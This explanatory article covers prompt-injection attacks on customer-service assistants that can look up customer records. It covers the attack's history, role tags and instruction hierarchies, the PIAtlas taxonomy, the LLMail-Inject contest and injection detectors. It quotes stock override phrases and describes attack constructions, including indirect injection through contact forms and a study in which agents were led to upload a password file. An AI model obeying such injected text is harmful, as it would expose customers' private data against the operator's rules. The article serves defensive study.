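# "Ignore previous instructions": prompt-injection attacks that seek customer records

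## What does an "ignore previous instructions" attack on a customer-service assistant look like?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the company running the software or the person using it. The best-known version opens with "ignore previous instructions" and then asks for something the model would otherwise withhold. An attacker can ask a customer-service assistant with access to the company's customer database for other people's names, addresses and orders. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. It held that position for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few, as Infosecurity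 Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### The parts of the assistant

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its context is everything it takes in before producing a given reply. A customer chatting with an assistant sees only a fraction of that context. The company that deploys the assistant, called the operator, writes a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the software places in the context before any conversation starts. The customer's message follows. The software may then add retrieved material, such as a page of the returns policy found by a search, or earlier emails from the same customer.

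Many operators also give the model tools, which are external functions it can call. Because the model cannot open a database itself, it writes a short structured request that names the tool and includes, for example, an order number. The surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the result to the context, and the model uses it to write a reply. A model that can act through tools is called an agent.

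A fictional online shop keeps 200,000 customer records in its customer relationship management system (CRM), a database of customers and sales. Its assistant handles 20,000 support chats a day, about one every four seconds, so no employee reads the replies before they go out. The assistant has a customer lookup tool that takes an email address or order number and returns a name, delivery address, phone number and order history. The system prompt contains instructions to help with orders and returns, stay polite, and discuss a record only with the customer it belongs to.

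Normally, a customer asks where her parcel is, the model calls the lookup with her order number, the software returns her record, and the model replies with a delivery date. In this first, careless design, the lookup can also return any of the other 199,999 records. Only one sentence in the system prompt is meant to keep a curious stranger from getting another customer's address.

### Where the attacker's text enters

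Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and classification of published attack texts, use what has become the standard notation for all this. They write the context as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, stored memories. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d purely as information. Model vendors also rank these sources by authority, and Damianakis and Psounis condense several vendors' documents into tiers, which look like this for the shop:

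| Part of the context | In the shop | Who can write it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, system prompt | Rules on orders, returns and privacy | The operator | High |
| u, user message | The customer's question | Anyone who opens the chat | Medium |
| d, data segments | Lookup results, policy pages, old tickets and emails | The shop, and anyone who ever filled in one of its forms | None |

Under this ranking, text from a lower tier must not, by default, override an instruction from a higher one, however commanding it sounds. A prompt injection breaks that rule. It can work because models receive rules and data as one stream of text.

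In a direct injection, the attacker opens the shop's chat window, poses as a customer and types the attack. If it works, the stolen record appears in the attacker's own chat a few seconds later.

In an indirect injection, the text is in one of the segments of d, and the attacker never has to talk to the assistant. He might submit it through the shop's contact form. Two days later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the open tickets. The software pastes the form's contents into the context with everything else, and the model acts on a sentence in them as though the employee had typed it. The employee has done nothing unusual and may notice nothing. This version is harder in one respect, because the reply goes to the employee and the attacker still needs an outbound channel, a route for the data to leave the shop and reach him.

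Damianakis and Psounis also state the attacker's aim as a formula. Call the injected text x, the model's response R and the attacker's objective O. The attacker looks for the x that achieves

sup over x of Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = true ]

where JUDGE is a fixed test of whether the response meets the objective in violation of the rules. For the shop, O might be "the reply contains the address of a customer other than the one in the chat". There is a probability in the formula because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same text can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. The supremum (roughly, the highest value that any choice of x can reach) is there because the attacker gets to choose. A shop that tests its assistant against one fixed list of attack texts learns how often those texts work, its attack success rate on that list. The figure that matters to the shop is the rate for the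 best text an attacker can find, which may be a good deal higher.

### The override phrase and the request

The textbook attack on the shop's assistant begins with an override phrase, "ignore previous instructions", which is aimed at the system prompt. It then asks for what the attacker wants, such as other customers' addresses. Damianakis and Psounis similarly distinguish the request, meaning the behaviour the attacker wants, from the construction, meaning how the injected text is built to get that behaviour. An override phrase belongs to the construction, and it has many alternatives. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), for example, lists instruction override as one kind of direct injection, alongside "role hijacking", in which the attacker gives the model a new persona or claims special privileges.

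The override and the request for data can each occur without the other. In a harmless example from the programmer Simon Willison's series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025), a user of a translation app tells the model to drop its instructions and write a poem about a pirate, and it does. A visitor could likewise get the shop's assistant to write a limerick. That would completely defeat the operator's instructions without exposing any of the 200,000 records.

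The more worrying attacks don't use the phrase "ignore previous instructions" at all. Willison imagines an assistant that can read its owner's email and send replies. An attacker emails the owner and asks for the latest sales figures to be sent to an outside address, without mentioning earlier instructions. Similarly, a visitor to the shop's chat might politely explain that he is picking up a parcel for a neighbour and needs to check her address. If the model looks it up and answers, it has disclosed a customer record, though no sentence in the chat looks like an attack. The harm depends on the request and on what the assistant can access. The override phrase is only one of many ways to get the request granted, which is a large part of the problem with filters that search for it.

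If the shop's system prompt had never mentioned whose records the assistant may discuss, the visitor's request for the neighbour's address would have overridden nothing. Damianakis and Psounis hold that an attack with no operator or user instruction to override is not an injection, however it is phrased. By that standard, the leak would have happened because an assistant with too much access did what a visitor asked. The distinction makes no difference to the neighbour, but it should matter to the shop, because a model with perfect resistance to injection would still have leaked the record.

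### Jailbreaks and leaked system prompts

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean a jailbreak, and Willison tried to clear up the confusion in a March 2024 post. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain content, such as instructions for making napalm, while prompt injection attacks an application. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else. Damianakis and Psounis ask whether the attacker's text overrides an operator's or a user's instructions. By either test, talking a model with no system prompt into producing a dangerous recipe is a jailbreak, not prompt injection.

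Jailbreaks and injections also carry different risks. Willison thinks the most common risk from a jailbreak is embarrassment, when someone tricks the model into an ugly remark and posts a screenshot. The harm an injection can do depends on what the application can do, and the shop's assistant can look up customers. A leaked record also contains nothing that safety training would mark as forbidden. The assistant routinely gives customers their own home addresses, and the same sentence becomes a data breach when it goes to someone else. Willison therefore warns anyone buying a detector, a filter meant to recognise injections, that one trained on jailbreak examples may block the napalm request but miss the email about sales figures, because that email is dangerous only in the particular application.

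Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can help an attacker get past defences against injection.

In system-prompt extraction, the attacker instead wants the operator's standing instructions. Damianakis and Psounis count this as a prompt injection because it breaks the application's rules, and *A Layered Security Framework* also classifies it as direct injection. OWASP ranks the exposure separately. Its 2026 list, as given in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, puts prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and "hidden context exposure" eighth.

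A leaked system prompt would reveal the shop's returns rules, the wording of the privacy sentence and perhaps the name of the lookup tool, which could help someone plan a better attack. The leak would be serious in itself if a careless developer had put a password in the prompt. But it would not contain any customer's record, because the records are stored in the CRM and enter the context only when the lookup runs. Many public demonstrations of prompt injection are just screenshots of an assistant reciting its instructions. Such a screenshot is weak evidence that anyone could have obtained customer data from the assistant.

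### The attack's origin in 2022

Several people working with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, found the attack independently within a few months. The security company Preamble found that it worked on classification tasks and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI acknowledged the report within thirty minutes. Preamble made it public in September, in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 13 May 2022, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack" that would make the model repeat its original instruction. This is the earliest known use of the term, as Willison acknowledged in August 2025.

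The attack became widely known in September 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside, a data scientist at Copy.ai, posted a set of demonstrations on Twitter (the copy in the AI Incident Database's *Report 2093* is dated 12 September, probably because of a time zone difference). In the first, Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt instead, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that it must not follow them. GPT-3 still output the same taunt.

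Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack the next day, 12 September, apparently unaware of the tweet from May. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command where the site expects a user name can make the database run it. Willison pointed out that developers who built on GPT-3 were doing much the same thing when they added a user's text to the end of their own instructions. He also showed that the method could extract the prompt itself.

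The first successful public attack came within days, against a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. The bot held no customer records, but users soon got it to repeat nonsense, threaten the president and reveal its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work "in the 'we' form".

In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro measured how often such attacks succeed. They named two goals: goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model print a phrase he chose, and prompt leaking, in which he makes it print the application's own prompt. They built a tool that assembled simple handwritten attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them against 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. The best attacks on the newest GPT-3 version succeeded 58.6% of the time at hijacking and 23.6% at leaking.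 Hijacking succeeded only 13.8% of the time on the smallest version, so the more capable model was easier to hijack. Small changes in wording had a large effect, and the least effective leaking attack worked only 2.9% of the time.

These numbers come from 2022 models and are no guide to current ones. Perez and Ribeiro found that GPT-3 printed a harmless phrase in 70% of attempts and a violent slogan in 49.3%, so it seems to have been somewhat better at resisting violent content than at resisting the override itself. A customer's delivery address looks harmless, so the model may be less likely to withhold it. None of the 35 applications could have leaked an address, because they did plain text tasks such as correcting grammar and had no database. The most an attacker could steal was the prompt.

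## Why does a model follow text that tells it to drop its instructions?

A language model has a single input, a sequence of tokens. When an employee at the shop asks the assistant to summarise the open tickets, the software joins the system prompt, her request and the text of the tickets into one long string. From that string the model computes

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again. The notation C = ⟨s, u, d⟩ has three slots, whereas the model has one. Nothing in the formula records that the shop wrote the fiftieth token and a stranger wrote the nine-hundredth, so any information about authorship has to be in the string as well.

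### Role tags and training

The software marks each change of speaker with a role tag, which is a special token. One tag opens the operator's instructions, another the user's message, and others the model's own replies and the results of its tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes these tags as the intended defence against prompt injection, since a tag also signals how much authority the text after it carries. An attacker usually can't forge the tags. If a customer types the characters of a tag into a chat window, the provider's software passes them to the model as ordinary text, not as the special token.

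Nobody designed the tags as a security measure. In a plain-language account of their work, Ye and colleagues recall that GPT-3 in 2020 might answer "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it continued whatever text it received. People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made the text look like a dialogue. In 2022, ChatGPT replaced those typed labels with tags that only the software can insert. Developers later added a tag for tool results, which now marks the web pages, emails and database records that agents receive.

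A tag has an effect only because of training. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it on example conversations in which users' requests get helpful replies. In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag nearly always reads like a question or a request, so a model that learned to act on anything that sounds like a request would do as well on those examples as one that learned to act on text under a user tag. Developers now add examples in which the tag and the wording don't match, but these can cover only some of the wordings an attacker might try.

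Damianakis and Psounis trace the override phrase's effect to the same two causes: models are trained to obey instructions, and they only weakly separate the instructions they should follow from the untrusted text they read. The phrase works, when it does, by making some continuations more likely than others. No rule in the software clears the system prompt when the phrase appears. Models should sometimes obey it, as when an employee changes her mind halfway through a task and tells the assistant to forget her request and do something else. The same sentence in a customer's ticket should have no effect, so the model has to infer who is speaking.

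### The instruction hierarchy

The shop's three tiers of authority simplify the rankings that vendors publish. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a fuller one. It calls the operator the "developer" and reserves the word "system" for OpenAI's own messages, so the shop's system prompt has only the third-highest rank. The October 2025 edition has six:

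| Rank | What has this rank | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override | A rule against giving out people's private information |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages | Nothing the shop controls |
| Developer | The operator's instructions | Returns rules, the privacy sentence |
| User | The user's messages | A customer's question |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override | Tone and style |
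| No authority | Tool results, files, quoted text, the assistant's own earlier messages | Customer records, tickets, emails |

When two messages have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. Several of OpenAI's examples use the override phrase. In one, an operator sets up a maths tutor that gives hints without revealing solutions, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should give another hint. In another, a customer uses the phrase to demand a car for one dollar, and the sales assistant should decline.

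Anthropic similarly distinguishes three "principals" for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, operators and users. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the rankings are not an industry standard. Vendors disagree about details such as how much weight a model should give to its own earlier replies, but they broadly agree that text from a tool has no authority of its own.

That rule has exceptions, which make it hard to automate. OpenAI lets someone with authority delegate it to a piece of data. In one example, the operator of a customer-service assistant pastes in a customer's stated preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include instructions to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer asks for. The model should follow the first instruction and ignore the second, although both are in the same quoted block. People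 can also delegate authority implicitly. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature expects a coding assistant to follow the conventions written in the project's files.

OpenAI asks the model to use judgement in such cases. The model should ignore instructions in tool results that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask before following any that might do serious harm. The hierarchy is therefore a policy that the model has to interpret each time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The company also advises operators to put untrusted text in marked blocks, because without them it can be extremely difficult for a model to tell an injection from the operator's own words.

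### Why SQL injection had a fix

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack that programmers learned to prevent. Suppose the shop's website has a page where customers type an email address to track an order. If the website pasted the address straight into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a visitor could type text that changes the command.

A parameterised query prevents this. The developer gives the database a command with a gap in it:

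SELECT status FROM orders WHERE email = ?

The database works out the structure of the command from this text alone. The visitor's input is sent separately and can only fill the gap. If he types SQL, the database searches for a customer whose email address is that piece of SQL and finds none. His wording can't change the command, because the database works out its structure before filling the gap.

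In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people who hope for a similar fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, since "there is only ever 'next token'". He concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He said that detecting attacks, training models to favour real instructions and marking which text is data can all help, but that each tries to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

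A role tag, like the question mark in the SQL command, shows where outside text belongs. The database's code keeps that text separate from the command, but a role tag is only one more token that shifts the model's probabilities. SQL also has a grammar that determines which characters form a command, and English has no comparable rules. "Please send the replacement to my new address" might be an instruction to the assistant or a fact about what a customer wants, depending on who is reading it and why. The software also cannot stop the model from responding to a ticket's contents, because the model needs them to summarise the ticket.

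David C suggests treating the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The shop's visitor can't access the customer database, but the assistant can, so the visitor only needs to trick the assistant into using that access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage, for instance by designing the system to restrict what the model can do after it has read untrusted text.

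SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. By his account it peaked around 2010, after websites had built databases into everything and few had protected them, and it took about a decade of breaches for safer defaults to spread. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to stop it.

### How the role-confusion study measured the tags

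The NCSC's argument is about what the architecture guarantees, but a model might still learn to respect the tags very well, just as people learn to ignore advertisements without a barrier in the brain that blocks them. Ye and colleagues tested this by measuring which role a model internally assigns to each token.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state h and estimates which role the token has. For each role r it gives a probability

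P(r | h)

and the team called the probability for the user role "Userness", with "Toolness", "Systemness" and so on for the others.

Real conversations are poor training data for a probe that should respond to tags alone, because user text has a user tag and also sounds like a user, and the probe could pick up either. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of neutral web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five tags (system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply, and tool). Only the tag differed between copies of a passage, so a probe could learn only the trace that the tags leave in the hidden states. The team also checked that the probes could identify roles in real, correctly tagged conversations that were not in their training data.

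The next test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose internals anyone can inspect. With the correct tags, the model's replies scored 96% for the reply role. Ye and colleagues then removed every tag. A probe that had learned only the trace of tags should have failed, but the replies still scored 92%. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, and the replies scored 92% for the reply role and 1% for the user role. Writing in the style of a role evidently leaves much the same trace as that role's tag, and when the two conflicted, the scores followed the style.

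To test the kind of conflict an injection creates, the team took users' messages from 200 real conversations and measured their Userness, or how strongly models registered them as user text, first under the correct user tag and then under a tool tag. If models relied on the tag, Userness would fall to about zero under the tool tag.

| Model | Userness under the user tag | Userness under the tool tag | Toolness under the tool tag |
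|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tag had only a small effect, and the result was similar in deeper layers of the models. In the shop, this would mean that when a sentence in a ticket reads like an employee's request, the model also represents it internally largely as one.

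These results bear mainly on indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, so the outcome depends on whether the model treats the operator's text as more authoritative than the user's. Ye and colleagues found that, at least in gpt-oss-20b, position affected this more than the tag did. Untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% for Systemness, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. Even when the prompt came first, its Systemness fell quickly from one token to the next. If the shop's model behaves the same way, a privacy sentence at the end of a long system prompt may influence it less than the sentence's author expects.

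The team also collected 160 cases in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness, measured before the model wrote anything, partly predicted which instruction the model would follow. It scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the length of the text scored 0.59.

### From measured confusion to stolen files

Ye and colleagues tested whether probe readings are connected with what the model does, using an agent running gpt-oss-20b. They asked it to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to upload a file of passwords and keys from the agent's workspace to an outside server. They kept the command the same but used 212 versions of the text around it. Some versions attributed the command to the user, some to a tool or to the assistant, and some to nobody.

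The team ran 1,000 attempts and sorted them into bands by the Userness of the command. The agent sent the file out in 2% of attempts in the lowest band, and the rate rose almost steadily to 70% in the highest. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A false statement about who is speaking therefore had much the same effect inside the model as a real tag would.

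Userness had a strong effect even in a statistical model that held the stated role constant. By the model's estimate, ten percentage points more Userness raised the odds of a successful theft by about 80%. This suggests that the successful versions weren't simply more persuasive. The wording of the command can't explain the pattern either, because it never changed.

It is harder to establish whether the confusion causes the obedience. Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, repeated much of the study on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then altered the model's hidden states directly, leaving the text unchanged, to test whether this would change its behaviour. One method was too weak to change the behaviour even along a direction chosen for that purpose. Another changed it, but so did random alterations of the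 same size. He also found that the probe lost its predictive power when he compared only texts in the same style, which hints that it may measure something that accompanies the real cause.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probes were meant only as a measurement, and that the 1,000 attempts are better evidence. The author argued that any hidden third factor in those attempts would have to respond to real tags, respond to false claims about the speaker and influence obedience, which would make it the same thing as role perception. This is a reasonable answer for the agent experiment. Mogford's tests don't contradict it, because they used a different attack and only 16 questions. The study shows convincingly that Userness predicts theft in one small model, and somewhat less convincingly that Userness causes the theft.

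### Can models tell instructions from data?

Willison (2026) read the study as confirming that models cannot separate privileged text from untrusted text. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, and the study itself provides the best evidence against it.

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in 100 web pages and gave the pages to agents running OpenAI models up to GPT-5. The injections were fake user commands to upload the same kind of file. Every model ignored them in 98 to 100% of cases, except gpt-oss-20b, which ignored them in 74%. A model that could not distinguish the page from its user at all would have obeyed far more often. The team's published sample prompt also contained a warning about malicious commands in the page. This may have helped, but a model has to distinguish the page from the user to use such a warning.

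Ye and colleagues explain the good results differently. They argue that a model can resist an injection either because it registers the text as tool output, whose instructions it shouldn't follow, or because it recognises a pattern from similar attacks in its training. They think current models rely on recognising patterns. Their main evidence is an unfamiliar attack they designed, which raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all the models, including those that had ignored nearly every ordinary injection. By the time they wrote their plain-language account, the leading closed models could mostly resist that attack too. The team suspects that these models had learned to recognise the new pattern and had not become better at perceiving roles.

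The table of Userness scores partly supports them. User-style text under a tool tag registered as user text almost as strongly in gpt-oss-120b as in gpt-oss-20b (85.2% against 87.6%). But the larger model followed at most 2% of the ordinary injections, and the smaller one 26%. The comparison is rough because the scores come from everyday chat messages, not the injections. Still, something other than perceiving roles clearly seems to have protected the larger model.

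Memory of past attacks is not the only possible explanation. A model may also ignore a command that is unrelated to its task, as OpenAI asks it to, and uploading a password file has nothing to do with summarising an encyclopedia article. Neither form of protection would help the shop much, because its assistant looks up addresses all day, so a request for one matches no suspicious pattern and fits the task. Ye and colleagues also point out that if models become wary enough to suspect every upload request, they get in the way of users with good reasons to upload something.

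Models therefore do distinguish instructions from data, often very well but imperfectly, using wording, position, context and, to a small extent, the tags. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, the security commentator Bruce Schneier (2026) highlighted the team's conclusion that the boundaries between roles inside a model are continuous, so an injection can push text partway across one. Better training can make this harder.

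Parameterised queries, however, give a different kind of protection against SQL injection. They work against every input, including those nobody has thought of, and a developer can know this without testing. With a language model, developers can only measure how often the attacks somebody has tried succeed. Even a 2% success rate is not very reassuring when the attacker can try again. If each attempt on the shop's assistant had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 87%, and the shop normally handles a hundred chats in about seven minutes.

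## Why does blocking the phrase not stop the attack?

The shop's developers could add a filter that rejects any chat message containing "ignore previous instructions", but it would stop only attackers who use that exact phrase. Someone could write "disregard what you were told earlier" instead. The filter compares strings of characters, so it would miss this version, which has no word in common with the original. The model responds to meaning, and the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

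A better filter cleans up the text before searching it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* describes such a filter for a customer-support chatbot. It standardizes unusual characters and spacing, decodes common encodings and compares the result with a library of known attack patterns. The paper still calls such matching "inherently brittle" against new wording.

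Adding phrases to the blocklist helps only slowly, because attackers can reword them in so many ways. If an override phrase has four parts and each part has ten common substitutes, there are 10,000 versions of it, even without changing the word order or language. A longer list also blocks more honest customers, such as someone who might write "ignore previous instructions, I'll be at home" after changing her mind about where the courier should leave a parcel.

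### How many wordings are there?

Damianakis and Psounis give the size of the problem. If a model's vocabulary V contains |V| different tokens, the number of possible texts of k tokens is

|V|ᵏ

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, or roughly two English sentences. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody can list all these texts or test a model against more than a tiny fraction of them.

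Nearly all possible inputs are gibberish that would do nothing. The attacks that work are sentences people wrote, using a fairly small number of methods. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that attacks built the same way are similar enough that paraphrasing one produces another, while small changes rarely turn one method into a different one. If so, a defender could test each method instead of every wording.

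The researchers found partial support for this. They ran 4,663 attack templates (attack texts with the specific request removed) through an encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, which was instructed to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic. A second program grouped the templates without access to the researchers' classification. The groups agreed with that classification at 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

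The agreement came almost entirely from templates within the same benchmark, which is a published set of test attacks. In a coarser grouping of the same templates, two from one benchmark landed in the same group 98% of the time if they used the same techniques, and 39% of the time if they didn't. Templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques shared a group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The grouping evidently depended more on each benchmark's wording than on the method of attack. A detector trained to recognise a method from one benchmark may therefore miss it when another benchmark words it differently.

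### Six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis published the classification, called PIAtlas, in October 2026. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions: reading the text, attributing it to a source, ranking it against other instructions, weighing the reasons for complying, judging the situation and choosing a form of reply. An attacker can keep the request the same and change the part of the text that affects any one of these decisions. This gives six classes, which they divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

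They then labelled the 4,663 templates, which came from thirteen benchmarks, and a random sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant that had working defences.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark templates | Share of contest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, such as its claimed rank or emphasis | 99% | 99% |
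| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | The form of the text, so that checks miss what the model can still read | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason for complying, such as authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, so that refusing is harder | 8% | 12% |

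The columns add up to more than 100% because attacks combine methods. The median benchmark template belongs to two classes.

Override phrases are one of seven techniques under instruction manipulation, so the 99% figure for that category does not mean that nearly every attack contains one. The figure is high almost by definition, because every injection gives the model some instruction, and even a plain command with no other feature counts as instruction manipulation.

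Rewording is one of eight obfuscation techniques, which also include translation and encoding. A reworded override phrase belongs to two classes because it cancels earlier instructions and uses words that a filter may not catch. The shop's phrase filter covers only one wording of one of the 34 techniques.

The difference in obfuscation, 5% in the benchmarks against 69% in the contest, is the most important result for anyone choosing a filter. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence turn to methods that the benchmarks largely leave out. However, a language model assigned the labels, and when Damianakis labelled 300 of the attacks by hand, the correction lowered the contest figure to 63%. The sample also over-represents submissions that made the assistant act, and it comes from a single contest. These limitations don't come close to explaining a difference of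 nearly 60 percentage points.

### What happened in the email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a prompt-injection contest that researchers at Microsoft and several other institutions organised. Each participant wrote an email to a fictional user, who then asked an assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. An attack succeeded if the assistant read the email, no defence flagged it, and the assistant used its email tool to send the right content to the right address. At the hardest level, participants had to make the assistant send a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox, which is much like stealing a customer record. Participants knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked.

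Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions to a prompt-injection contest, and fewer than 1% succeeded. Many submissions were duplicates. Damianakis and Psounis counted each distinct text once and put the success rate at 1.4%, or 2.2% when they included a similar contest.

The results of the first phase suggest that avoiding detection has a price:

| First-phase submissions | Number | Made the assistant use its email tool | Also had the right address and content |
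|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 180,000 | 7,200 (4%) | 3,000 |
| Detected | 183,000 | 34,000 (19%) | 21,400 |

The detectors flagged about seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have fully succeeded. The attacks they missed were much less likely to get the assistant to act, presumably because a model is more likely to ignore wording mild enough to look innocent.

For the second phase, the organisers added a filter that blocked the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them. This was a far more capable version of the shop's phrase filter, because it measured how similar each sentence was to known attacks. Participants still found new attacks that made the assistant send the email. The organisers later ran a commercial-grade text classifier over the successful attacks, and it caught 68% of those from the first phase but only 49% of those from the second.

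Many of the successful emails read like ordinary office correspondence. Abdelnabi and colleagues reproduce one that resembles a friendly note from a coworker asking about an overdue message, and it contains no override phrase for a filter to match.

### Detectors that judge meaning

Most detectors calculate the probability that a piece of text is an injection. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software blocks or flags anything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent messages.

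To train a detector, developers collect attacks and harmless messages, label them, and adjust the detector until the probabilities it assigns match the labels as closely as possible. The detector usually works on an embedding of each message, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so it may recognise a paraphrase it has never seen.

Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection*, an undated post, describes how the large CRM vendor's research team trained a detector for customer-record systems. The team first listed the kinds of attack that mattered for a CRM, including attempts to extract personal data. It combined public attack collections with CRM-related prompts, which people labelled, and used language models to write more examples where a category had too few. For some of these, a model inserted harmful content into safe text, so that the detector had to learn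 fine differences. The team then attacked the detector with automated tools and used the failures to guide the next round of training. Salesforce gives no error rates, so a customer can't tell from the post how well the detector works.

In *A Layered Security Framework*, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each of 800 attacks twice to train their classifier to recognise paraphrases. The classifier caught 72% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5.1% of ordinary customer questions. The test attacks came from the same pool as the training attacks, so a new attacker would probably succeed more often. When the researchers added two more layers of defence and examined 32 attacks that still got through, they attributed 12 to new phrasing that the classifier had missed.

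Other designs do better. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran three types of detector over the contest attacks that had made the assistant use its email tool:

| Detector | How it works | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text | 60–68% | 43–49% |
| TaskTracker | Compares a model's internal state before and after it reads the email | 76–95% | 90–99.8% |
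| LLM judge | Asks a second language model whether the text is an injection | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The ranges cover different versions. Combining all three types caught 99.8% of the first-phase attacks.

These detectors raised no false alarms on the harmless synthetic emails in the test, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. The organisers had calibrated the detectors partly on 300 such emails, and zero false alarms in 300 messages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. Real mailboxes are also messier than synthetic ones.

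Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, take a different approach for assistants with a narrow purpose, such as customer service. They start with about 30 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt breaks the assistant's rules and the other respects them, and neither is an attack. They run both through the model, record its hidden state h at the last token, and average the differences:

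v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, and the plus and minus signs mark the rule-breaking and the acceptable prompt. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to "this request is against the rules". For each new message, the detector calculates how far the hidden state points in that direction:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The detector does this at several layers, combines the scores and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. It is based on the idea that a model often represents a request as breaking its rules even while an attack is causing it to comply. The detector missed fewer than 1% of attacks in the team's tests and took 0.11 seconds per message.

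The shop could use this method only if it ran its own model, because companies that rent a model over the internet don't normally see its hidden states. Wang and colleagues' example is also easier than the shop's problem. Their assistant should discuss only recipes, and an attacker asks it about recycling. A request for a neighbour's address is about deliveries, so it may stand out much less.

### Why do detectors flag innocent messages?

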